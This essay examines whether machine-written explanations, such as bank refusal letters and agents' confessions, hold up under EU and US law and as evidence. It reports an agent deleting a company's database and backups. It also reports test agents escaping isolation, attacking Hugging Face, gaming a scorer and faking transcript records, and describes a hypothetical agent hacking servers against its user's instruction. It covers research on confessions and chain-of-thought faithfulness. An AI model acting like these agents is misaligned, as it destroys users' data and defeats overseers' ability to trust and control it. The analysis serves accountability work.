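Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* extends to decisions that a person makes with a machine's help. It applies when an organization makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Assessing creditworthiness is one of the listed uses, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the duty falls on the deployer, not on the company that built the model. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already grants the same right, so it matters most when the GDPR's equivalent right is unavailable because a person took a real part in the decision.

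She can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. To explain the system's role, the hurried manager would have to admit that the model had in practice made the decision and written the reason, and that he had checked only the tone.

Article 86 requires a "meaningful" explanation but does not explicitly require an accurate one. It is hard to see how a false explanation could be meaningful, though, and the Court of Justice has already read the same word in the GDPR as requiring an explanation of what actually happened. A court would probably read Article 86 the same way. If the bank ignores her request, she can complain to the authority that supervises AI systems in her country, but the Act itself gives her no right to compensation.

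It is not clear whether she has this right yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus regulation, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the general starting date remained 2 August 2026. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones the obligations in the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since August.

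A bank could reply that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. On that argument, no lending model will legally be high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 cannot apply to one before then. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of uses, which covers her case. She could add that the European Union justified the delay by saying that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late, and that a bank doesn't need a technical standard to explain why it refused someone. Her reading seems more natural, but it is untested.

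### Public bodies that change their reasons

If a government agency had refused the loan, she could ask a court to review the decision. In the United States, the court would have to assess the decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The leading case on this rule is *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during its reorganization, and had based the order on principles it believed the courts had established. The Supreme Court found that those principles did not support the order, and refused to uphold it on the better grounds the Commission offered in court. The Commission then reconsidered, reached the same result for reasons drawn from its own expertise, and won when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1947.

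An agency may thus explain its original reasoning more fully, but it must make a new decision to rely on new reasons. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the Court applied this rule to a memo that a new secretary had written nine months after the decision under review. The distinction would be difficult to apply to a language model. If an official asks the model to expand on last month's refusal, the extra paragraph comes from a new run, and the official cannot tell from its wording whether it elaborates on the original reasoning or makes up new reasons.

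*Chenery* also has a gap that matters for the letter, because the rule is aimed at reasons that appear after the decision, usually in litigation. If a model refuses a loan and writes its reason a second later, researchers would call that reason a post-hoc rationale. But the agency would issue the refusal and the reason together, so they would look contemporaneous to a court.

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) comes closer to the applicant's problem. The Secretary of Commerce had announced that the census would ask people whether they were citizens, and said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for a department that would request it. The Supreme Court accepted that the evidence before him could have supported his choice. Although he had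 given an adequate reason on time, the Court sent the decision back, by five votes to four, because that reason was contrived and did not match what had happened.

The Court set limits on this. An official may have unstated motives alongside the stated one, and judges normally do not inquire into officials' thinking without a strong showing of bad faith. A public lender could argue that its staff had contrived nothing, since the model produced the false reason and they believed it. Whether an innocent false reason is as bad as a contrived one is an open question. The lender might still lose on the more ordinary ground that it had failed to explain its decision. The usual reluctance to question officials about their thinking is also a poor reason not to rerun a model.

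English courts take a position like *Chenery*'s but allow more exceptions. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, although many statutes do, and courts often require reasons for fairness. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), a council refused to house a homeless man and gave its reason in a letter. When he challenged the refusal, the officer responsible gave a different reason in a sworn statement. The Court of Appeal held that later evidence can clarify a decision letter and may, exceptionally, correct or add to it. It did not allow the council to replace its original reason, and it quashed the decision.

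### An arbitrator accused of using ChatGPT

People who judge disputes also have to give reasons. In 2025 John LaPaglia, a consumer, tried to overturn an arbitration ruling on the ground that AI had written it. He had lost the case against Valve, which runs the games shop Steam. The arbitrator had issued the 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas and New Year period.

SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* summarizes the allegations that the award stated facts neither side had put in the record, and that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing in the past and wanting to finish the award before a trip. The petition, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes, argued that the arbitrator had exceeded his authority by leaving the decision to a machine, because the parties had agreed to let "a neutral arbitrator" decide.

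It also offered ChatGPT's opinion as evidence. A law clerk had pasted a paragraph from the award into ChatGPT and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. ChatGPT replied that the awkward phrasing, redundancy, incoherence and overgeneralizations suggested an AI. Plenty of human writing has those faults, and nothing suggests that ChatGPT had any evidence besides the style.

The judge dismissed the petition without ruling on any of this. Law360's *Judge Won't Nix Alleged AI-Tainted Award In Gaming Fight* (2025) reported the dismissal on 9 December, and LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that LaPaglia had not shown that a federal court had jurisdiction over the case. Nobody has established in court that the arbitrator used AI for the award, and *LaPaglia v. Valve* is not authority for or against an arbitrator using AI in that way.

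The petition is still useful because it raises a different objection from the one in *Department of Commerce*. LaPaglia complained about facts from outside the record, which would be a fault in any award, whoever wrote it. But his main complaint was that the wrong decision-maker had decided the case. If that objection is sound, flawless reasons would not have saved the award, and an arbitrator who made up his own mind and then had a model draft the text might have done nothing wrong. The American Arbitration Association, under whose rules the case was heard, seems to draw a similar line. Its guidance lets arbitrators use AI if they exercise independent judgment, check the output against trusted sources and tell the parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*.

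### Would the bank's letter comply?

None of these rules forbids a machine to write the letter. But if the refusal was based on the postcode, a letter that attributes it to employment history violates Regulation B, would not satisfy the GDPR, and probably falls short under Article 86, however fluent it is.

If the eight months did decide the outcome, the American applicant has received slightly more explanation than the law required. A European applicant who asked for an explanation could probably demand more than "too short", because that leaves out what other data the model used and how much longer she would have needed.

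A bank that has never tested its model might also send a thousand letters that name the right factor by luck. Those letters satisfy Regulation B, which requires the stated reasons to be accurate but doesn't specify how the lender must know that they are. But the bank would struggle to prove their accuracy if challenged.

A letter that says only that she does not meet the bank's twelve-month employment requirement may be honest, but it would still breach Regulation B if her postcode caused the refusal. The lender has to give the factors behind this decision, not a rule that would have supported it. If the bank automatically refuses everyone with less than twelve months' employment, the commentary requires it to disclose that specific factor, and "length of employment" is the right reason to give.

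Courts will also have to decide how much proof of accuracy to require. A factor might have the largest SHAP score, be the one whose change reverses the result, or be the one discussed most in the chain of thought. The first two will mostly agree in a simple points system, but they may be different factors in a language model, where the effect of one detail can depend on all the others. The law does not yet specify which one the bank should put in the letter.

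European data protection authorities can demand all the information they need from a company, so they could have the test run without waiting for a lawsuit. In the United States, much depends on an applicant or an agency suspecting that something is wrong, and a plausible letter makes that suspicion less likely.

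## What is an AI system's own statement worth after something goes wrong?

After harm comes to light, investigators can treat an AI system's statements as evidence without accepting them as an account. A regulator can learn from the bank's letter to the applicant even if it is false. If a model refused people by postcode but wrote a thousand letters citing employment history, those letters would be good evidence that the bank never tested the model's explanations.

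### A deleted database and a written confession

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that when asked to explain itself, the agent wrote a confession listing the specific safety rules it had violated.

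Anyone with the rules and a record of the deletion could have compiled that list. The agent presumably had both in its input, so the list is probably accurate, but it does not show why the agent deleted anything.

The permissions explain much more about the scale of the damage than the agent's confession does. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the hosting provider, Railway, let a single command erase a storage volume without confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data. The agent used an access token it had found, and PocketOS had not realized the token allowed deletions. A confirmation step would have given a person the chance to stop the deletion whatever the agent's reason for it, but someone who read only the confession might conclude that the company needed a more obedient agent. Crane himself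 emphasized the surrounding systems more than the model's decision.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises readers to treat the details with caution because some of them come from the chatbot. This applies particularly to the claim that the agent deleted the volume to fix a credential mismatch. A log could show that the deletion followed the mismatch, but not that the mismatch was the agent's reason for it. Crane is also an unhappy customer of the companies he criticizes, though Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that he and the provider agree that the data has since been restored.

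### Before the act and after it

Reasoning that an agent wrote before it acted is generally better evidence than its answer to a later question. This is partly because the earlier reasoning, like the loan model's chain of thought, may have influenced the action. The agent also wrote it without knowing the outcome, whereas if someone asks afterwards about a deleted database, the agent's input already includes the deletion.

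Courts often prefer a note a witness made at the time to the witness's recollection at trial, for similar reasons. But a human witness usually remembers something, while an agent may have lost all the relevant information. In the OpenAI incident discussed below, some of the agents' computing environments reset themselves, returning the agents to an earlier state. An agent questioned after a reset would have had no record of its latest actions, but could still have produced a fluent explanation of them.

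The reasoning a system recorded at the time is generally better evidence than an answer it gives later, but there are exceptions. The recorded reasoning may leave out what mattered. In that case, a later answer can at least give investigators something to check, although research on introspection gives them little reason to accept it unchecked. Changes in how developers train models could also make recorded reasoning less reliable.

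The wording of the question matters too. Someone who asks "Why did you ignore our safety rules?" tells the agent that there were rules and that it ignored them, so an answer admitting both adds nothing. Training can make models overly agreeable, as OpenAI acknowledges in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), so they may be particularly likely to go along with such a question. When users asked Grok for a remorseful statement and a defiant one about the same images, it wrote both.

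An investigator could first ask an open question, such as what happened between three and four o'clock, in several fresh copies of the conversation. If the agent confesses when accused, the investigator could also put the same accusation to an agent that broke no rules. If that agent confesses too, the first confession is very weak evidence.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's July 2026 incident left investigators with a large amount of recorded reasoning. The company was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must use a particular software weakness to obtain a secret string called a flag. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then invited two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behavior.

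The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and on about 1,300 transcripts that include the raw chains of thought. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said that they had broken in to steal solutions to the test.

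Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting those flags, because OpenAI had not included a check on how they were obtained. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any run that had not used the intended weakness. They therefore thought they had to make a cheat look legitimate, and hoped that records of other runs on Hugging Face would show them what the scorer looked for.

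Investigators would have had trouble discovering this from server logs alone. An agent that breaks into a site and downloads private test data appears to be stealing answers. Investigators could understand the attack as an attempt to study the scorer only if they knew what the agents had wrongly inferred about it, and the evidence for that is in the agents' reasoning and messages.

METR also had an AI system tag the reasons that appeared in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several tags.

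| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these tags carefully, and the difference between 97 and 89 is weak evidence of which motive was stronger. The agents' circumstances are better evidence for METR's conclusion. They could already generate the flags, and many had become very confident that their own tasks had no legitimate solution to steal.

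Many agents also tried to tamper with their transcripts. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. When their reasoning about transcripts mentioned a target, it was the scorer. This affects how alarming the tampering was, but only if the agents wrote down their real aims.

In this case, the reasoning sometimes helped to expose false records of actions. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. One transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". In its next piece of reasoning, the agent expresses excitement that the trick worked. All the faked commands METR found were obvious small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. METR is not sure why the agents showed no interest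 in altering their chains of thought, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read.

### Summaries and missing records

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, in six days, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model accounted for about 5% of the attackers, and METR says it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

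For example, one attacker used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code and described the change as harmless. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that summarized the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second GPT-5.6 Sol agent then suggested that the first might have made the episode sound too worrying, partly because other attackers had approved the plan. METR saw no evidence that either agent was lying, but it was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. A court or regulator that received only the summaries could have missed the deception.

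Fuller access also let the investigators correct their own mistakes. They first took "PHASEONE" in the messages to be a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that was directing many of the others. For their first two visits, OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way can't be used to estimate how many agents stayed out of the attack. The later set included nearly every agent that had used the main message board.

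Even then, METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on that board. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, though it and the investigators agreed on the questions together. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, and it limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought, so some of the reasoning in the published report is paraphrased. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day, but METR had not seen it in advance and did not check its claims.

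In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because OpenAI controlled the redactions and any future access. Another pointed out that the company had let the investigators return twice when their data proved insufficient. METR admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

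The investigators also could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a reasonable precaution after a large attack, and an interview with the model might not have been worth much anyway. But without the model, nobody could rerun the test. With it, investigators could have told new agents in a secure environment that the scorer would check only the flag, and seen whether they still became interested in Hugging Face. That would have tested METR's conclusion about motive more directly than further reading could.

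### Can recorded reasoning prove awareness of a risk?

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), considers a made-up case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent built by company Y. She tells it to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact. She wants it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent needs a document with her details, but the cloud provider that stores the document is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into the provider's servers, causes further downtime and exposes other people's data, which criminals use for identity theft.

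Before the hack, the agent wrote in its chain of thought that the step was high-impact and that it would normally have consulted Alice, but that she would be asleep and the class might fill up.

This looks like an admission that the agent knew the risk and took it anyway. The text is good evidence that Alice's instruction reached the agent and that the agent's processing had connected it with this step. Y would find it hard to claim afterwards that the agent had failed to register the instruction. It is less certain that the agent went ahead because Alice was asleep, since it might have hacked the server even if she had been awake. The IMDA paper, which reports the views of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, warns that a chain of thought may not accurately represent how an agent reached its decision.

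Even if the text were completely faithful, it would not show that any person knew of the risk. The lawyers agreed that an agent cannot meaningfully be held accountable, so its "knowledge" matters only if the law can attribute it to a person or company. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about a trading program that followed fixed rules, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing it. When building the assistant, nobody at Y could have known about one night's maintenance. But if Y had kept hundreds of earlier transcripts in which its agents overrode users' instructions because the users were asleep, those transcripts could be strong evidence of what Y knew or should have known.

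The paper also considers using the chain of thought to decide what caused the harm. It suggests that the agent's reasoning could answer someone who blames Alice for not giving stricter instructions, since the agent ignored the ones she gave and would probably have ignored stricter ones. That inference seems too quick, because the agent's stated reason for setting her instruction aside was that it could not reach her. Adding "if you can't reach me, do nothing" might have stopped it. Rerunning the agent with that sentence added would be a better test than arguing over the transcript.

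### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to make later statements more reliable by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to admit when it has broken its instructions. After its main answer, the model writes a second output, called a confession, in which it lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and admissions in it don't affect the reward for the main answer.

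In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a letter from a chef, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes the letter and labels each sentence with the required number, but the first sentence, labeled 12, has only 11 words. In its confession, the model reports that it did not comply, which a reader can verify by counting the words.

OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. A model that misbehaved in 10 cases out of 100 and failed to confess in 4 of those 10 would score 4% on this measure, even though it had failed to confess to 40% of its violations.

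More detailed figures appear in *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a newsletter summary of the research. In tests for hallucination, meaning invented facts presented as true, the results were:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but about 22% of its confessions were false. These rates are approximate because the figures behind them add up to only 95.3%. An investigator who accepted every confession would catch most of the real hallucinations but also blame the model for many that never happened. The model did worse on some of the other tests, and in one of the twelve it confessed to less than half of its misbehavior.

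These rates also don't carry over to the PocketOS agent, which ran on another company's model. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that even GPT-5 was much less likely to confess before the special training.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a judge that the model could fool. The model learned to fool the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all of its failures. OpenAI thinks this is because telling the truth is usually easier than making up a consistent story that will get past a judge. It calls the work a proof of concept. It says most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its own mistake.

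The method depends on not penalizing the model in training for what it confesses. The Center for AI Safety warns that training a model against the behavior it confesses might make it behave well or might teach it to hide its misbehavior. Confidential reporting schemes for pilots work on a similar principle, because pilots who expect punishment may stop reporting. A forum that wants honest confessions may therefore have to impose consequences on the developer or deployer instead of the model. OpenAI also notes that a confession focuses on whether the model broke an instruction, whereas a chain of thought can show how it came to do so. Even an accurate confession would leave much about the model's motive unexplained.

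### Machine statements in court

American evidence law is more developed for statements by people than for statements by machines. Under the federal rules, hearsay is an out-of-court statement by a person, offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, largely because nobody can cross-examine an absent speaker. Text that a machine generates by itself usually isn't hearsay. A loan officer's written explanation might therefore face a hearsay objection that a model's explanation would not, even though nobody can put the model under oath.

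The law professor Andrea Roth addressed this gap in *Machine Testimony* (2017). She argued that some machine output, like testimony, is only as credible as its source. A machine can be false by design, express its results unclearly, or analyze its data badly. In place of an oath, Roth suggested safeguards suited to machines, such as rules for their design and operation, access for the other side before trial, and chances to test them and challenge their results. For the loan applicant, this could mean a right to have an expert run the bank's model on her application with a different postcode, which would help her more than asking the model further questions.

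A proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would cover some of these statements. It would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness and the same evidence from a person would have to meet the standard for expert testimony. The court could admit the evidence only if it met that standard, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. The proposal exempts the output of simple scientific instruments. The rule would fit METR's table of motives quite well, because a model produced the table by analyzing the transcripts. It would fit a raw chain of thought less well, because a party would offer that as a trace of what the agent was doing rather than as expert analysis.

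The federal judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025. On the usual timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027, so no federal court applies it yet. Under the existing rules, a party can authenticate a machine's output by showing that the process behind it produces accurate results. This is fairly easy to show for a server log, but much harder for a model's statement of why it acted.

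## What would a machine-written explanation need in order to count?

A bank that wanted its machine-written refusal letters to withstand a regulator's scrutiny would have to meet five conditions. Someone must test each explanation against what the model does. Someone must also check it against records that the model did not write. The applicant must be able to question the explanation. The bank must follow the stated reason in later cases of the same kind. Finally, a named party that can be sanctioned and can change the system must adopt the explanation.

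A bank could meet all five today for an ordinary loan, though it would have to build some of the arrangements itself. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies and found that the tools closest to the model, such as logging, are the most mature. Tools for oversight and redress are less developed, and researchers have tested them mostly in simulations.

### Meeting the conditions

The test is to rerun the application with the stated reason changed. One rerun is not enough, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, sampled 30 responses to every version of a prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B wrongly said in 26 of 30 responses that a function in a short piece of code returned numbers from 2 to 9, when it returned 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max"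 and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses, so the names were causing it, which few people would have guessed from reading the answer.

Karvonen and colleagues counted a change as mattering if it moved the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as not mattering if it moved it by 15 or less. They left out the cases in between, but a bank can't. If the model refuses an applicant's unchanged file in only 18 of 30 runs, her refusal was partly due to chance, and a letter explaining it only by her employment history leaves that out.

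The changed application also has to make sense. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* criticizes earlier tests for using incoherent cases, such as medically inconsistent patients. The bank could change the applicant's time with her present employer to two years, but not to twelve, because she has worked in the trade for only nine.

A payslip can confirm the eight months. To repeat the decision, the bank also needs the application as she sent it, the exact version of the model, and the instructions and settings it ran with. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that providers update models and deployers rewrite prompts, so a regulator may inspect a different system from the one that runs a week later. They found no standard format for keeping this information with each output. A bank that rents its model should run its tests while the provider still offers the version that made the decision.

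The bank needs an employee who must answer follow-up questions by a deadline and can order a rerun. If the applicant asks whether she would have got the loan had she stayed with her last employer, the employee should rerun her application with that change instead of asking the model to predict the result.

A bank can bind itself to its explanations by storing every reason it gives and having a simple program check new decisions against them. Suppose it refuses an applicant, telling her that it requires twelve months in the present job, and the next week its model approves someone with eight months and similar debts. The program would hold the approval until a person either justified the difference or reopened the first refusal. The bank could still change its policy, but it would have to do so openly. Someone would have to decide which cases count as alike, and applicants could dispute that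 too.

The last condition requires more than a signature. A bank can't retrain a model it rents, and Chaturvedi and colleagues think accountability most often breaks down here, between deployer and provider. But the bank can rewrite the model's instructions, require a person to approve each refusal, or replace the model. That is enough control if the officer who signs has the authority to use it. How often officers overrule the model is one sign of whether they use that authority. If they have never overruled it in thousands of letters, they are probably not reviewing much.

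### Conditions for each role

| Condition | Evidence of why the model refused | The bank's account | The machine's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test against behaviour | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Check against records | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Answers to follow-up questions | Useful | Needed from the bank's staff | Needed from the machine |
| Same reason in later like cases | Not needed | Needed from the bank | Needed across copies and updates |
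| Adoption by a party that is open to sanctions and can change the system | Not needed | Needed | The machine would have to be that party |

The first column covers only letters used to show why the model refused, because even a false letter can be evidence that the bank was careless.

The bank's loan model could meet the first two conditions. It might partly meet the next two if it had a record of its past answers. It can't meet the last, because it has nothing to lose and no control over how the bank uses it.

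### Testing 200 letters

In a hypothetical example, a bank refuses 200 applications and gives a short employment history as the reason in every letter. It reruns each application with a longer history, and 130 are approved. It then restores the original history and changes only the postcode, and 30 are approved.

The bank can now claim that in 130 of the 200 cases, the model would have approved the applicant if she had been in her job longer and nothing else had changed. The result doesn't show that those 130 letters are complete, that the other 70 are false, or that postcodes mattered in only 30 cases.

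The two totals also leave out how far the groups overlap. All 30 of the postcode cases might be among the 130, or none of them, so the number of refusals that neither change reverses could be anything from 40 to 70. The bank has to report the results case by case. Suppose they are:

| Does a longer history reverse the refusal? | Does another postcode reverse it? | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 118 |
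| Yes | Yes | 12 |
| No | Yes | 18 |
| No | No | 52 |

In the 118 cases, the refusal depended on the reason given in the letter. In the 12, it depended on both the history and the postcode, so the letter is true but leaves out what the applicant would most want to know. The bank should withdraw the 18 letters, because those people would have got a loan by moving house but not by having a longer history.

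The 52 are harder, because two grounds may each have been enough for a refusal. Suppose the model refuses anyone with less than a year in the job or with debts above 40% of income. One of the 52 has been in her job for eight months and has debts of 45%. Changing either fact alone would not reverse the refusal, so a careless tester would conclude that neither mattered. The same problem arises in law when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone.

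The bank can deal with this by first removing the other reason for refusal. It lowers her debts to 30% of income, then runs the model once with eight months in the job and once with two years. If the model refuses the first version and approves the second, her short job history was enough for a refusal even without the debts, so her letter is true but incomplete. Likewise, the postcode may have been enough for a refusal in some of the 52 cases, so it counted against at least 30 people.

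Testers should decide in advance which rival grounds to remove, because by improving enough of a file they can make almost any remaining weakness look decisive. Testing changes in combination also adds work quickly, since ten factors allow ten single changes but 45 pairs.

A low overall fault rate would not show that any one letter is sound. Suppose 24 of the 200 applicants live in the same district, and all 18 of the letters that the bank should withdraw went there. The bank could truthfully report that only 9% of its letters had this fault, but the rate in that district would be 75%. Even that rate describes a group, so an applicant who lives there would still need the bank to rerun her own file to find out whether her letter was faulty.

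### Training the explanations and decisions to agree

The bank could try to train the model to write fewer false letters, instead of catching them afterwards. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) carried out a version of the consistency training that several of them had proposed in a position paper. They asked Llama-3.1-8B in one conversation how it handled a type of request, such as one encouraging discrimination, and gave it a request of that type in a separate conversation. Copies of the model, each instructed to judge from a different ethical standpoint, scored how well the response fitted the stated rule, and the researchers used the scores as rewards.

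They first trained only the explanations. To test the result, they had another model write requests that Llama's stated rule implied it would refuse. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% after, mainly because the new rules described its behaviour better.

They also tried the reverse, training the behaviour to fit the stated rules. Llama then refused 62% of such requests. Attempts to get harmful answers out of it succeeded 0.5% of the time instead of 15%, but it also turned down 10% of harmless requests instead of 1%. This is the kind of training that would make a stated reason bind later decisions, but a 62% refusal rate is well short of that. The model was small and the task was not lending, but a bank that used this method would still need the program that compares new decisions with old reasons.

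A large advantage of this approach is that nobody has to know the model's true reasons beforehand. Pres and colleagues showed this with a model that had learned to imitate 100 biased coins. They rewarded it for reporting biases that matched its own flips. On ten coins left out of this training, the fit between reported and actual bias rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. A model trained on the correct biases of the other 90 coins reached 0.62.

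It is less clear how far such training carries over to new kinds of influence. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for chains of thought from which another model could predict their answer to a changed question. With planted hints, their main score rose by about 35 points. The score penalizes both hiding a hint's influence and inventing one:

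score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

The gains extended to hints the model had not seen in training. But predictions improved by only about 2 points when the changed question was simply a related question, and Hase and Potts found no transfer between the two kinds of training. Training also helped less with hints against an answer, where the score rose from 53% to 57%, than with hints in favour of one, where it rose from 34% to 72%. It usually lowered accuracy on the task itself by a point or two.

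Karvonen and colleagues offer a warning for anyone training a model to write better letters. They trained models on explanations from their own investigations. The models' explanations then helped weak readers predict the models' behaviour, but misled strong readers with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Because it is more specific, "Twelve months would have been enough" is more useful than "too short", but also more harmful if it is false.

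Training worked better when models only had to answer yes or no about whether a given change would alter their behaviour. But a different model trained on the same data did equally well. This conflicts with some of the evidence for privileged access and suggests that a bank could have a separate model write its letters.

### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that people can understand without a separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argued that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace the model, while any other explanation is wrong somewhere and the reader can't tell where. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. A few short rules about age, sex and previous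 offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did.

Rudin expects this to be common when the data consist of meaningful items such as age or income. Many models then tend to predict about equally well, and one of them is likely to be simple. Loan applications mostly contain such data, and lenders have used readable models, in the form of scorecards, for decades. Anyone with the scorecard could add up the applicant's points, see how many she lost for the eight months, and confirm that she lost none for her postcode. The bank would hardly need to test its letters, because it could calculate the reasons directly.

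One reply is that simple models may be less accurate. The models that score highest on credit benchmarks are large sets of decision trees, too big for a person to read, so a bank that switched to a scorecard might lose some accuracy. Pres and colleagues note in their position paper that building structure into models by hand has often achieved little compared with scaling them up. They mean structure of a more general kind, but their caution seems fair for free text, such as letters from employers, and matters less for a form with a dozen fields.

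Another reply is that people may not make good use of a readable model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), using models that predicted apartment prices. People who could see how a small model worked predicted its output better, but seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to absorb.

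A scorecard can also discriminate even though its rules are visible. It might give no points for postcode but several for owning a home, and home ownership may vary widely between districts. A reader can see the points for home ownership but would need data on the applicants to see their effect.

### Rules with a record

The bank could instead write its policy as rules that an ordinary program applies in order. An invented version might be:

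1. Refuse anyone with less than twelve months in the present job, unless they have at least five years in the same trade.
2. Refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income.
3. Approve everyone else.

The program records each step. For an applicant whose debts are 30% of her income, the record shows that she has been in her job for eight months, that her nine years in the trade qualify her for the exception, that her debts are within the limit, and that the program approved the loan. If the policy had no such exception, she would know whom to argue with, because particular people wrote the first rule.

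A language model could still read the payslips, fill in the fields and turn the record into a letter. Errors could enter at these steps. If the model took the eight months from the wrong payslip, the program would keep a perfect record of a mistaken decision. Chaturvedi and colleagues write that "a log records production without establishing correctness". They also call documentation the easiest mechanism to mistake for accountability.

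Rules work badly for cases nobody foresaw, such as an applicant with three years in the trade whose last employer closed down. A person has to be able to make an exception, and the record has to include the exception and the reason for it.

### Gaming the tests

Some tests resemble the planted-hint tests but add only one word to the input. An explanation fails if it leaves out an added word that changed the answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* that a model can always pass by repeating its whole input as the explanation. The bank could pass the same way by sending letters that list every item on the application form.

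Their remedy is to measure the correlation between what matters and what the explanation mentions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that testers change 100 details across a batch of applications and 20 of the changes alter the decision. If the letters mention 16 of those 20 details and only 8 of the other 80, the correlation is about 0.66. Letters that mention all 100 details include every one that mattered but get no credit, because they don't distinguish the details that mattered from those that didn't.

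Siegel and colleagues compared 62 models and found that longer explanations tended to mention more of both the words that mattered and those that didn't. Some apparent differences in faithfulness were due to length.

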